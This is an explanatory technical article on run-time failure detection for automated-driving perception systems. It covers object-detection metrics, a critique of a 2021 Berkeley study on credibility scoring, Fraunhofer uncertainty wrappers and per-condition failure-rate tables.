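# From offline metrics to run-time failure detection in perception systems

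## What does an offline metric tell us, and what is missing at run time?

A perception system is the part of a machine that turns sensor data into a description of its surroundings. In an automated car, it takes camera images, often with radar or lidar (laser distance measurement) data, and gives the planning software a list of nearby vehicles, pedestrians and other objects. Deep neural networks now do most of this work. They learn it from labelled examples, so engineers have no written specification to check them against line by line.

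Before release, engineers test a perception system on stored images that people have already labeled correctly. These labels are called the ground truth, and a performance measure computed from them is an offline metric. On the road there is no ground truth, and if the system overlooks a pedestrian, nothing in its output marks the omission. A failure detector, also called a monitor, is an extra component that signals during operation that perception is failing or likely to fail. Engineers build it using what they learned from labeled data, but it must work without labels.

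### One image through an object detector

An object detector is a model that outputs boxes around the objects in an image, each with a class label and a confidence score. In a street scene with four pedestrians, the network proposes many candidate boxes, often several for the same person, and gives each a score between 0 and 1. Most detectors then remove duplicates by non-maximum suppression, which *YOLO26* (2026), an analysis of one recent detector family, describes as keeping the highest-scoring box and deleting every other box that overlaps it beyond a set limit. Intersection over union (IoU) measures this overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The YOLO26 detectors skip non-maximum suppression because their network outputs one box per object.

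Next, the software discards every box that scores below a confidence threshold, which Ultralytics, the company that develops YOLO26, sets to 0.25 by default. Further filters may follow. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) built a simulated car with a threshold of 0.3, so its planner would not receive a pedestrian whose box scored 0.29. Objects that passed the threshold reached the planner only after the tracker had followed them for four consecutive frames.

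In a test, a scoring program compares the surviving boxes with the ground truth. A box that overlaps a labelled pedestrian with an IoU of at least 0.5 is a true positive (TP). Each labelled pedestrian can match only one box, the one with the highest score, and any box left over is a false positive (FP). A pedestrian without a matching box is a miss, or false negative (FN). Two ratios follow:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

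The miss rate is one minus recall.

### Equal mAP, unequal miss rates

Precision and recall both depend on the score threshold. Lowering it raises recall and usually lets in more false positives. Average precision (AP) avoids the need to choose a threshold. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted as the threshold varies across all scores. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over the object classes, and the version used for COCO, a standard benchmark of everyday photographs, also averages over ten IoU requirements from 0.50 to 0.95. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a COCO mAP of 40.9 to 57.5 out of 100, depending on model size.

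A deployed detector runs at one fixed threshold, its operating point, whereas a benchmark sweeps the threshold to trace the full curve. For this sweep, the validation software from Ultralytics lowers the threshold to 0.001, which is 250 times lower than the default for ordinary use. The benchmark figure therefore depends partly on boxes that the deployed system discards.

For example, two detectors each output five boxes for the scene with four pedestrians. Both get the third box wrong and the other four right.

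| Rank of box | Correct? | Score, detector A | Score, detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | yes | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 3 | no | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 4 | yes | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 5 | yes | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Precision down the list is 1 at the first and second pedestrians, 3/4 at the third and 4/5 at the fourth. Benchmarks smooth the curve by replacing each precision with the best value at equal or higher recall, so the 3/4 becomes 4/5. AP is then (1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.8)/4 = 0.9 for both detectors. At a threshold of 0.25, however, detector A finds all four pedestrians with one false positive, while detector B keeps only two boxes and misses the other two pedestrians.

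AP does not reflect the difference because it depends only on the order of the scores, as *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) pointed out. Lowering the threshold would fix detector B. The paper also gives an example of two detectors that both have an AP of 0.5. One finds half the objects and makes no false positives, and the other finds every object but adds a near-duplicate box for each. The first detector's misses are harder to fix, because no threshold can recover objects for which the network never proposed a box.

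AP also does not help in choosing the operating point. In a later paper, *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020), Oksuz, Cam and colleagues noted that discarding boxes only shrinks the area under the curve, so AP is highest with no threshold. The mismatch between AP and performance at a fixed threshold also occurs outside constructed examples. *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026) ranked the detector YOLO11n first by mAP, but at a fixed threshold of 0.05 it found 1,465 apples, missed 46 and produced 920 false positives, which was not the best balance of precision and recall among the models compared.

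A threshold suited to one model can be badly wrong for another. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested detectors that look for missing people in drone images, and chose each model's threshold by the best balance of precision and recall on clear images. On the same dataset, the chosen threshold was 0.99 for one architecture and 0.45 for another. In *TRUE-Colon* (2026), a study of polyp detection in colonoscopy video, switching one detector from a threshold shared by all models to its own raised its precision from 0.398 to 0.577 and lowered its recall from 0.720 to 0.651. Any estimate of how often a deployed detector misses things therefore has to be reported with the threshold used.

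### The average and the single image

Fixing the operating point still leaves the larger gap. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, write an offline metric as an expected loss over a dataset. With equal weight on every example, and with $f$ for the model, $x_i$ for an input, $y_i$ for its ground truth and $\ell$ for a measure of error, it is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

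(Strictly, mAP does not fit this formula, since it ranks the boxes from all images together. It is still one number for a whole dataset.) Now call an output a failure, $F = 1$, when its error exceeds a stated limit $\varepsilon$. A failure detector needs a different quantity, the probability of failure given the input in front of the system:

$$p(x) = P\big(\ell(f(x), Y) > \varepsilon \,\big|\, X = x\big)$$

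The capital $Y$ is the unknown correct answer. Engineers can look it up in a test but not at run time, so the failure detector has to estimate $p(x)$ from $x$ and whatever the system computes from $x$.

The average failure rate in a test is the mean of $p(x)$ over the test images, and very different functions can have the same mean. Suppose a detector fails on 200 of 10,000 test images, a rate of 2%. If 200 of the images show fog and 80 of the failures are among them, the failure rate is 40% in fog and about 1.2% on the other 9,800 images, so the 2% average describes neither group. If half of the car's images in a given week are foggy, the overall failure rate rises to nearly 21%, even though the model has not changed.

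Aich and colleagues observe that recorded driving is almost entirely uneventful, so an average over it can obscure performance in the rare dangerous moments. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's drone tests, one detector found 89% of people in clear images, 86% under the strongest simulated rain, and none under the strongest simulated loss of light. Its recall averages about 36% across all nine kinds of image degradation at that strength, a figure of little use to a pilot flying in rain or at dusk. These effects were synthetic, but on 300 real night images the same detector found only 2 of 759 people. The night scenes were also urban, unlike its training data, so darkness may not account for the whole loss. An operator who sees no detection boxes also can't tell whether a hillside is empty or the detector has missed the people on it.

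Breaking the test results down by condition helps at run time, but it does not show whether the detector works on a particular image. In the fog example, the detector still works on 60% of the foggy images, and we cannot tell which ones from the fog alone.

The designer of a run-time monitor must choose what counts as a failure. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, a tutorial by Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), lists four errors an object detector can make: missing an object, reporting one that isn't there, assigning the wrong class and giving the wrong size. A monitor might target any of these, or a drop in overall quality. The designer must also choose a time scale. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which studies the road maps a car draws from its own sensors, distinguishes tracking aggregate degradation over time from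 predicting failure frame by frame. Only frame-by-frame prediction lets the car reject an individual output.

### Two meanings of "online"

The literature contrasts "offline" with "online", which has two senses that are easy to confuse. In driving research, "online" usually refers to a closed-loop test. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) distinguishes passive scoring on a fixed labelled dataset from active evaluation, in which the model drives and its actions change its later inputs. Schreier and colleagues tested 16 object detectors this way in a driving simulator to learn whether better offline scores go with better driving.

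In research on monitoring, "online" means during operation and without labels. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes the task as checking a robot's performance in deployment, where ground truth is not available. In a closed-loop test, ground truth is available because the simulator provides the position of every vehicle; Schreier and colleagues logged the true boxes as the car drove. A system can therefore go through a thorough closed-loop evaluation and still have no way to detect a failure on the road. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey, uses "online" for both simulated driving and safety monitors. "Run time" is a less ambiguous term for the setting of failure detection, which has to work without labels.

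### Evidence available without labels

Since a failure detector cannot observe errors directly, it has to infer them. Cheng and colleagues sort the indirect evidence into four kinds:

- **Redundancy.** Another sensor or model looks at the same scene, and disagreement suggests that one of them is wrong. A lidar return from a solid object where the camera system reports empty road is an example.
- **Domain knowledge.** Some outputs are physically implausible, such as a truck that jumps ten metres sideways between two frames.
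- **Consistency over time.** Objects do not normally vanish and reappear, so a box that flickers from frame to frame is suspect.
- **The network's internal state.** Unusual patterns of activity in its hidden layers, or an uncertain spread of output probabilities, can point to an input unlike those in training.

The four sources miss different failures. Two cameras behind the same dirty windscreen may agree and both be wrong, and a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every frame creates no inconsistency over time. Waiting for more frames also delays the alarm. At ten frames per second, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 1.4 metres per frame, so it travels about seven metres during a five-frame check. Designers therefore combine sources. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) pairs a monitor that compares different perception models with one that looks for unfamiliar scenes, although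 its first evaluation was qualitative and did not test the automatic switch to a fallback.

The confidence score can only partly substitute for all this, because a missed pedestrian has no box above the threshold and so no score to inspect. Even when an output has a score, the score can be misleading. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. For around 4,000 of them, it named a digit with a probability of at least 0.95. Calibration is the problem of whether engineers can correct such scores and whether the correction lasts.

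### Distribution shift and the two errors of a failure detector

The clothing pictures are an extreme case of distribution shift, a difference between the data used for testing or calibration and the data encountered in operation. Ferreira and colleagues define it more narrowly as a change in the mix of inputs while the rule linking an input to its correct label stays the same. Their definition covers fog, a failing camera sensor, and an overturned truck, which is a familiar object in an unfamiliar position. They treat a dog on the road separately when the detector has no class for dogs, because the detector then cannot label it correctly.

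Under that narrower definition, the function $p(x)$ stays the same and the car meets different values of $x$, but a monitor's estimates can still become wrong. Nobody can estimate $p$ for every possible image, so a practical monitor reduces the image to some evidence $e$, such as the average score of the boxes, and learns from labelled tests how often failure occurs at each value of $e$. The resulting probability, $P(F = 1 \mid e)$, is an average over all the images that share that value. Suppose failure occurred on 1% of the test images with an average score of 0.8, most of which showed sunny streets. If images taken through a wet lens also score 0.8 but failure occurs on 30% of them, the learned figure of 1% is too low when it rains.

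Detecting the shift differs from detecting failure, because a perception model can handle an unfamiliar scene well and also makes mistakes on images just like those it trained on. Ferreira and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should judge monitors by how well they identify wrong outputs rather than unusual inputs.

A failure detector can raise a false alarm on a good output or miss a bad one. The false alarm rate is the share of good outputs that trigger a warning, and the miss rate is the share of bad outputs that do not. A single accuracy figure is a poor replacement for these two rates. In the example with 200 failures in 10,000 images, a detector that never raises an alarm is 98% accurate but misses every failure.

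## What did the 2021 Berkeley study measure and propose?

In December 2021, two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed basing run-time warnings on offline robustness tests. In *Exploring Credibility Scoring Metrics of Perception Systems for Autonomous Driving*, Khandal and Vidyarthi (2021) added noise, blur and artificial weather to street images, measured how well an object detector performed on them, and asked whether any of the measurements could indicate that the detector was failing on the road. A car with such an indicator could hand control back to its driver in time. They did not build an indicator but offered their metrics as a foundation for one, and wrote that none of the metrics could run in a car in their current form.

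Run-time monitoring was already the subject of *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020). Khandal and Vidyarthi added an explicit plan for turning corruption test results into run-time rules, and enough numbers to check part of that plan.

The researchers used the detector YOLOv3, which Redmon and Farhadi presented in *YOLOv3* (2018). It reached a COCO mAP of 33.0, well below the 40.9 of today's smallest YOLO26 model. The researchers trained one copy on KITTI, a benchmark of labelled street images, and another on BDD100K, a set of 100,000 dashcam videos from the United States that Yu, Chen and colleagues described in *BDD100K* (2018). They trained both copies only on undamaged images, as a baseline for later comparison with detectors trained on damaged ones.

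In one of the study's examples, the detector labelled a pedestrian at the roadside as a cyclist, with a score of 0.1185. At a threshold of 0.25, the software would have discarded that box and missed the pedestrian entirely.

### Three metrics under noise and blur

Average label confidence is the mean score of the boxes the detector reports. For $K$ boxes with scores $c_k$, it is

$$\bar{c} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k$$

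Misclassification error is meant to be the share of predictions that are wrong, where $TN$ stands for true negatives:

$$E = \frac{FP+FN}{TP+TN+FP+FN}$$

This formula comes from image classification and fits object detection badly. A true negative would be a box the detector rightly did not draw, and *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) points out that every image has infinitely many of those. Khandal and Vidyarthi do not explain how they counted them. They also read an error of 0.141 as a precision of about 86%, which follows only if the count contains no true negatives and no misses. With 86 true positives, 7 false positives and 7 misses, the error is 0.14 but the precision is 86/93, or 92%. Their error figures are useful for little beyond comparing one condition with another.

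Flip probability measures how often a prediction changes when the image changes slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). With $m$ images and $n$ copies of each, where $x_j^{(i)}$ is copy $j$ of image $i$ and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the two predictions differ, the formula is

$$P_{\text{flip}} = \frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big(f(x_j^{(i)})\neq f(x_{j-1}^{(i)})\big)$$

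It uses no ground truth, so a car could in principle perturb the live image, run the detector again and count the changes, though this would take extra computation.

Khandal and Vidyarthi applied Gaussian noise (random variation in pixel values) and Gaussian blur, separately and together. They do not say which of their two trained copies produced the results.

| Corruption | Average confidence | Misclassification error | Flip probability |
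|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.953 | 0.141 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.922 | 0.252 | 0.0039 |
| Blur | 0.887 | 0.265 | 0.1835 |
| Noise and blur | 0.858 | 0.269 | 0.1842 |

### Do the metrics track the errors?

The error column requires labels, so at run time error is the quantity to predict. The other two columns are the candidate indicators, and both fail under noise. Noise raises the error by 79%, from 0.141 to 0.252, but confidence falls by only 0.031 and the flip probability stays below half a percent. The indicators respond more to the type of damage than to the number of mistakes. Blur produces nearly the same error as noise, yet confidence falls twice as far and labels flip 47 times as often.

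Khandal and Vidyarthi suggest comparing confidence with a threshold at run time. A threshold of 0.90 on the average would raise an alarm for blur but miss noise. A threshold of 0.94 separates the clean average from the other three, but these are averages over many images, and confidence varies from image to image. If average confidence on individual images follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03 (an assumed figure, since the study gives no spread), a threshold halfway between the clean and noisy averages raises a false alarm on about 30% of clean images and misses about 30% of noisy ones. Averaging over 25 independent images would cut both rates below 1%. However, successive video frames are far from independent because they show almost the same scene, and an alarm about the last 25 frames does not identify the bad one.

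Even an alarm that recognised noise perfectly would be a weak failure detector. If the error is the share of outputs that are wrong, then among 100 clean and 100 noisy outputs, an alarm on every noisy output would catch 25.2 of the 39.3 errors, or 64%, and three quarters of its alarms would be for correct outputs.

Average confidence can also rise when detection gets worse, because it covers only the boxes that score above the threshold. For example, if four pedestrians have scores of 0.90, 0.90, 0.35 and 0.35 and the threshold is 0.30, the average is 0.625. If haze lowers every score by 0.10, the software discards the last two boxes, so the average rises to 0.80 even though the detector now misses two pedestrians.

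Later work gives more reason for caution. In *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used corrupted images to learn how average confidence relates to mAP. They then estimated the mAP of four car detectors on datasets not used in the fitting. The typical error was 7 to 14 points, depending on the detector.

The low flip rate under noise has two possible causes. First, a label flip is a change of class, so an object that disappears in the noise may not count as one. Second, the formula in the Berkeley study may hide changes because it compares each noisy copy with the one before it, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich compare every noisy copy with the clean original. Under the Berkeley formula, a label that goes wrong at the first noise level and stays wrong counts as a single flip.

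That second cause cannot account for the whole gap. The study used perturbation strengths from 0 to 5. If this means six copies of each image, and so five comparisons, a flip probability of 0.0039 gives about 0.02 flips per image. At most 2% of the images would then have changed label at any point, while the error rose by 11 percentage points. Most of the added errors would be missed objects or stray boxes, which a check on labels does not detect. A check on the boxes may work better. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments*, switched off random parts of the network and measured how far the boxes moved. This tracked mAP closely across whole test sets, and better than changes in confidence did.

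### Fog, sun flare and snow

For weather, Khandal and Vidyarthi adapted mean corruption error, the main score in Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark for image classifiers. That benchmark applies 15 corruptions at five severities. For a classifier $f$ with error rate $E^{f}_{s,c}$ under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

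AlexNet, an older classifier, serves as a common reference. Dividing by its errors adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others and cancels the effect of summing over five severities. The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 ratios.

The Berkeley version replaces the error rate with mAP, uses three corruptions at three intensities, and has no denominator:

$$\text{CmAP}_c = \sum_{i} \text{mAP}_{i,c}, \qquad \text{MCmAP} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c} \text{CmAP}_c$$

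| Corruption | mAP, low | mAP, medium | mAP, high | CmAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.793 | 0.391 | 0.165 | 1.349 |
| Sun flare | 0.712 | 0.524 | 0.291 | 1.528 |
| Snow | 0.890 | 0.890 | 0.595 | 2.373 |

The final score is 1.75 out of a possible 3, because the formula adds the results for the three intensities without dividing by three. Adding a fourth intensity would raise the maximum to 4. Dividing the score by three gives 0.583, the average of the nine mAP values. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) had already averaged object detectors' results this way, then divided by the mAP on clean images to find the share of performance that remains under corruption. Khandal and Vidyarthi give no clean mAP, so that share is unknown. A YOLOv3 in *MetaDetect* (2020) reached 91.99% on KITTI, which would put the share near 63% if the two detectors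 and their test images were comparable.

The breakdown by class and weather is more useful to a vehicle than the overall score. In the heaviest fog, average precision was 0.406 for pedestrians, 0.347 for cars and 0.048 for trucks. For cars, it was 0.193 under the strongest sun flare and 0.700 in the heaviest snow. How far a car detection can be trusted therefore depends heavily on the weather.

Seated people were among the three worst-affected classes in all three kinds of weather, and Khandal and Vidyarthi attribute this to the class's rarity in the data. Rarity can explain only part of the pattern, because cars are the most common class in KITTI and had the largest drop under sun flare. Average precision for a rare class is also noisy because it is based on few examples.

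The snow results look wrong. All eight classes have exactly the same average precision at low and medium intensity, to three decimal places. Perhaps the two settings produced the same images, or someone copied a column. Khandal and Vidyarthi do not comment on it. (Their text mentions seven classes, but the averages match the eight in the tables.)

The weather simulation was crude as well. The snow effect turned random pixels white, and the fog effect blurred the whole image evenly. Fog did the most damage and snow the least. Michaelis and colleagues, using different corruption software, saw the opposite tendency. Their fog left local structure intact and did comparatively little harm, while noise in a few scattered pixels did a lot. The results for "fog" therefore depend on how it is simulated. Images of real weather were available, because BDD100K tags every image with weather and time of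 day. When Michaelis and colleagues tested a detector on the BDD100K images tagged as rainy, average precision was 27.6, against 27.8 in clear weather, though many of the rainy images show only a wet road.

Khandal and Vidyarthi trained their KITTI detector on 7,481 images, the same number of training images listed on the benchmark's own page, cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation*. The page also lists 7,518 test images, but Ultralytics notes that these have no public ground truth. Unless Khandal and Vidyarthi labelled new images themselves, the weather scores probably come from images on which the detector had trained. That would help to explain a perfect score for cars in light snow, and it would mean that the scores throughout the table are higher than the detector would achieve on new streets.

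### Two proposed run-time rules

The first proposal is a stricter entropy limit for images that contain rare classes. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible classes:

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

For three classes with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.11. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it is 0.80. A limit of 0.5 would accept the first prediction and reject the second. A rare class would get a lower limit than a common one.

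Khandal and Vidyarthi apply the limit to the output of a softmax, a function that makes the class probabilities add up to one. For YOLOv3's boxes, Redmon and Farhadi replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class, so a box can score highly as both "woman" and "person". Anyone applying the rule to YOLOv3 would first have to redefine the entropy. More fundamentally, the rule depends on knowing that a rare class is in the image, so the stricter limit isn't triggered if the detector misses a seated person.

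The second proposal is to require higher confidence in fog or snow for the car to keep control instead of handing over to the driver. Elsewhere in the paper, Khandal and Vidyarthi suggest that a higher confidence threshold would make the predictions themselves more accurate. That is a separate rule, and it risks discarding real objects. Suppose fog lowers a pedestrian's score from 0.55 to 0.40. Raising the threshold for keeping boxes from 0.30 to 0.50 would delete the pedestrian's box, whereas with a handover threshold of 0.50 the car would alert the driver. *Stochastic-YOLO* (2020) illustrates the trade-off in choosing a threshold for keeping boxes. Its models based on YOLOv3 had higher mAP and withstood corruption better at 0.1 than at 0.5, but their class labels were markedly worse at 0.1.

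### What the proposals still need

The car must recognise the weather before it can act on it. In 2018 the baseline network of Yu and colleagues tagged weather and scene type in BDD100K with an average accuracy of only about 50 to 60%. If the software mistakes heavy fog for light fog, it looks up an mAP of 0.793 instead of the correct 0.165. A rain sensor or a weather report could help with some conditions, but neither would detect sun flare.

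Engineers then have to convert the condition into an expected reliability. "Medium" fog in the Berkeley tests is a software setting that no instrument in a car measures. A physical scale would be easier to use. Michaelis and colleagues also tested a detector in simulated fog, defined by how much light it removes per metre. Average precision was 36.4 on clear images and fell to 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7 at fog coefficients of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. An alarm would still need a probability of failure rather than average precision.

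A "stricter" threshold also needs a specific value, and one that is too strict would in effect switch the system off in bad weather. Average confidence under noise and blur was 0.858, so a threshold of 0.90 would send most of those images to the driver, even though about 73% of the predictions were correct by the study's measure. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of weather also requires enough labelled failures in each.

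The last requirement is to test the finished alarm on labelled drives that were not used to build it, and to count its missed failures and false alarms. Khandal and Vidyarthi had no alarm to test, so they report neither figure. The test would need real fog and glare, because an alarm tuned on blurred images could do well on other blurred images and still fail on a foggy road.

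## Can test results for each condition be looked up during operation?

The most direct way to use test results in a moving car is to store them in a table. Engineers measure how often the perception system fails in each condition. During driving, the car's software detects the current condition and looks up its failure rate. The Berkeley severity tables could not serve this purpose because they held average precision instead of failure rates.

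A group at Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, has developed the idea in the most detail. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) introduced software that surrounds an existing model, treats it as a black box, and attaches to each output an upper limit on the probability that the output is wrong. *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, by Kläs and Jöckel, gives the example of a network that reports a 50 km/h speed limit sign three times. The limit is 0.2% in dry weather in Germany and 1.7% in rain of 7 mm per hour. At GPS coordinates in New York it is 100%, because the tests did not cover that area.

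### Inside an uncertainty wrapper

In *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022), a quality model turns sensor readings into factors such as rain or a dirty lens. It might use a rain sensor, or a separate network trained to recognise rain. A decision tree then sorts the current case by these factors. Each branching point splits on one factor, such as distance to the pedestrian, and each end point, or leaf, collects cases with similar failure rates. Separately, a scope check compares the situation with the limits of the tests, for example by GPS position.

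Building the tree takes one set of labelled data to determine the splits and a separate set to count the failures in each leaf. Gerber and colleagues spread the weather evenly over the first set so that it held plenty of bad weather to learn from. They matched the weather in the second set to ten years of German records, because the stored failure rates have to reflect the mix of conditions the car will meet.

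A tree merges combinations of factors when the differences between them don't affect the failure rate, whereas a full table needs a separate cell for every combination. A safety engineer can also follow the path to a leaf and judge whether the splits make sense.

### From failure counts to a stored limit

A leaf with 12 failures in 1,000 cases has an observed rate of 1.2%, but the next 1,000 cases might well contain 8 failures or 17. The wrapper therefore stores an upper confidence bound. One standard choice, the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the largest failure rate $U$ that remains compatible with $k$ failures in $n$ cases. It solves

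$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}U^{i}(1-U)^{n-i}=\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. For 12 failures in 1,000 cases, $U$ is about 1.9%. With no failures, the formula reduces to $U = 1-\alpha^{1/n}$, so 0 failures in 100 cases give about 3.0%. The leaf with the spotless record gets the higher limit because there is less evidence behind it.

The Fraunhofer examples often use 99.99% confidence, which requires many test cases. At that level, 0 failures in 100 cases give an upper limit of 8.8% on the failure rate, and a limit of 0.2% requires about 4,600 cases with no failures. Leaves with few cases are therefore of little use, and developers remove them. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023), which applied the method to recognizing cell types, removed leaves with fewer than 200 calibration cases for one cell type and fewer than 50 for the others.

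The confidence level applies to each leaf separately. In a tree with 20 leaves and 95% bounds, on average one of the stored limits may be too low, without anyone knowing which.

The formula also assumes independent cases, and video frames are not independent. Suppose the 1,000 cases come from 50 short clips of 20 nearly identical frames, and all 12 failures occur in the same clip. The evidence is then closer to one bad clip in 50, which gives a 95% bound of 9.1% on the share of bad clips, compared with the 1.9% a developer would store by counting frames.

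### Leaving the tested scope

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, combine the tested failure rate with the chance that the system is outside its tested scope. Let $p$ be the upper bound on the failure rate within the scope and $q$ the probability of being outside it. Nobody can sample everything outside the scope, so they assume that the system always fails there:

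$$P(\text{failure}) \le p\,(1-q) + q$$

Their example is a system that recognises stop signs in Germany and may miss at most 0.2% of them without a warning, at 99.99% confidence. To show this in a test on 100,000 images of stop signs, it must miss fewer than 149. If 0.05% of its use falls outside the scope, perhaps because the car has crossed into France, the bound from the test must fall from 0.20% to 0.15%.

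Wrong labels reduce the number of allowed misses even more. If 0.1% of the test labels are wrong and every one of them hides a failure, the recogniser must miss fewer than 64 signs instead of 149, even if the car never leaves Germany. A table with limits in the tenths of a percent therefore needs more accurate labels than most datasets have.

A GPS check restores part of the allowance. If border crossings account for half of the use outside the scope and the check catches 99% of them, the formula permits a tested bound of about 0.17%. More general checks compare live images statistically with the test images, and Fraunhofer IESE has demonstrated this approach on traffic signs and person detection. Kläs and colleagues recommend such checks but consider it questionable to quantify their benefit. Engineers can measure how often a check raises a false alarm inside the scope, but not what share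 of out-of-scope cases it would catch, because no representative sample of those cases exists.

### Accuracy on simulated pedestrians

Gerber and colleagues tested a wrapper around the detector YOLOv3 in the driving simulator CARLA, with pedestrians up to 25 metres away. The detector failed on about 28% of them. The researchers scored the wrapper with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability of failure and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise). Always predicting 28% would score 0.203. The wrapper's decision tree scored 0.122, so it explained about 40% of the variation in outcomes. Inaccurate probabilities contributed less than 0.001 of the tree's score. Nearly all the remaining error arose because individual leaves contain both successes and failures.

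That is a good result, but it depends on information that a real car may lack. The simulator had recorded each pedestrian's distance and degree of occlusion. When a camera system misses a pedestrian, it has no distance to use in the lookup. Lidar could supply one, but then the car has already detected an obstacle without the camera. The evaluation and calibration weather also came from the same records, so the study did not test what happens when conditions change.

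Hard splits in a decision tree can make its estimates jump. In an example from Gerber and colleagues, the estimated probability of failure rises from 16% to 43% when the distance changes from 11.450 to 11.451, though both figures are correct averages for their leaves. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives, and all five understated the risk of failure more than the plain tree did. A random forest, which averages many trees, had a slightly better Brier score of 0.119, but the part of the score due to inaccurate probabilities grew from under 0.001 to 0.113. The plain tree is therefore the better choice for a safety function, despite its jumps.

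*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared wrappers with conformal prediction, which outputs a set of answers that contains the right one with a stated probability. The wrapper gave a more reliable probability for a single answer, but conformal prediction was not designed for that task.

A car usually sees an object in several frames, but the uncertainty estimates for those frames can't simply be multiplied. If a sign reader has a 10% chance of error in each of ten frames, multiplying gives a one in ten billion chance that all ten are wrong. The true figure is far higher, because the same dirt on the lens can spoil every frame. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) avoids the multiplication by giving the decision tree extra factors, such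 as how many earlier frames agree with the combined answer and how many different answers have appeared so far. The tree learns from labelled sequences how strongly such agreement indicates a correct answer. In the paper's tests on traffic signs, both the combined answers and the uncertainty estimates improved.

### A table from real street images

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) breaks down the results of a YOLOv12 detector on real BDD100K images by weather and time of day. Every labelled person counts as one trial.

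| Condition | People found | People missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 23% |

The detector misses 35% of people on clear days, the same share as overall, and only seven percentage points more in rain at night. The factors that determine whether it finds a person, perhaps their size in the image or a parked car in front of them, vary mostly within a condition. A lookup by weather would therefore return almost the same miss rate for most of these scenes.

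Recall in fog at dawn or dusk stands out, but it is based on only 22 people. One-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson bounds put it between 9% and 42%, and the range is wider if several of the 22 appear in the same image.

The data contain only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. Herd and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every condition, which gives an expected recall of 33% here. A Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate would be 100%. The bound is the safer value to use for an alarm, because a car should not rely on its detector in a condition with almost no test evidence.

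The same table can predict performance for a different pattern of use. Software engineers call the expected shares of use an operational profile. With share $w_c$ and failure rate $p_c$ for each condition $c$, the overall rate is

$$p = \sum_c w_c\,p_c$$

A fleet might meet half of its pedestrians on clear days, 40% on rainy nights and 10% in fog at dawn. Based on the figures above, its detector would miss about 42% of them, compared with 35% in the test. The uncertainty about fog alone means the result could be anywhere from 40% to 43%. These weights must be shares of pedestrians because recall is calculated per pedestrian. Weighting by hours of driving would give fog too much weight if fewer people are out in it.

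This kind of average helps a company decide whether to operate its fleet in fog, but it can't be used to detect a failure on a single frame. It also relies on "rain" being as difficult for the perception system on the new routes as it was in the test, where the label often meant only a wet road.

### When the car misjudges the condition

Suppose a detector fails on 2% of clear frames and 40% of foggy ones, and 5% of the frames that the car judges clear are in fact foggy. The true failure rate on frames judged clear is

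$$0.95 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 40\% = 3.9\%$$

This is almost twice the stored 2%, and the few misjudged frames cause about half of the failures.

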